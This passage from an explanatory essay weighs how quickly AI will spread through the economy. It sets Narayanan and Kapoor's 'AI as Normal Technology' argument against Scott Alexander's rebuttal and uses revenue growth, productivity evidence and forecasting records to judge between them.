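Revenue has to come from people who use AI, and they may take much longer to adopt it than researchers take to improve it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption and diffusion through the economy as separate stages. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

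Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole buildings around the flow of production and trained workers for the new layout. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. After failures like that, hospitals have good reason to test new tools slowly, however well the tools score on benchmarks.

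Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, responded with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that people were adopting chatbots far faster than earlier technologies, and that professionals often used them without waiting for their institutions to approve. A doctor or lawyer can start using a chatbot immediately, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity.

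AI research is an even better example for Alexander's side. Anthropic can put 30,000 agents to work on its own code without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change, so slow diffusion elsewhere wouldn't directly stop AI from speeding up AI research. It could do so indirectly, because the labs borrow against future sales. If customers took decades to find valuable uses for AI, lenders would stop funding the labs long before then, leaving them short of chips for experiments.

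Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He considers revenue the hardest measure of progress to game.

The evidence on productivity is much weaker. Furman calls the signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large". Workers' own reports don't settle the question, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Fast adoption with little measured gain in productivity roughly fits the history of the electric factory, since firms can buy a tool long before they reorganize around it. It would also fit if the tools were less useful than buyers hoped, and a year or two of productivity figures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

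Forecasters as a group have been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

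Todd belongs to one of the communities that Dettmers criticized, but his two clearest examples are a revenue total and a test score, which leave him little room to interpret them in his community's favor. They are strong evidence against the view that AI would stall in 2026, but much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about the whole economy over decades. The revenue total of a hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.
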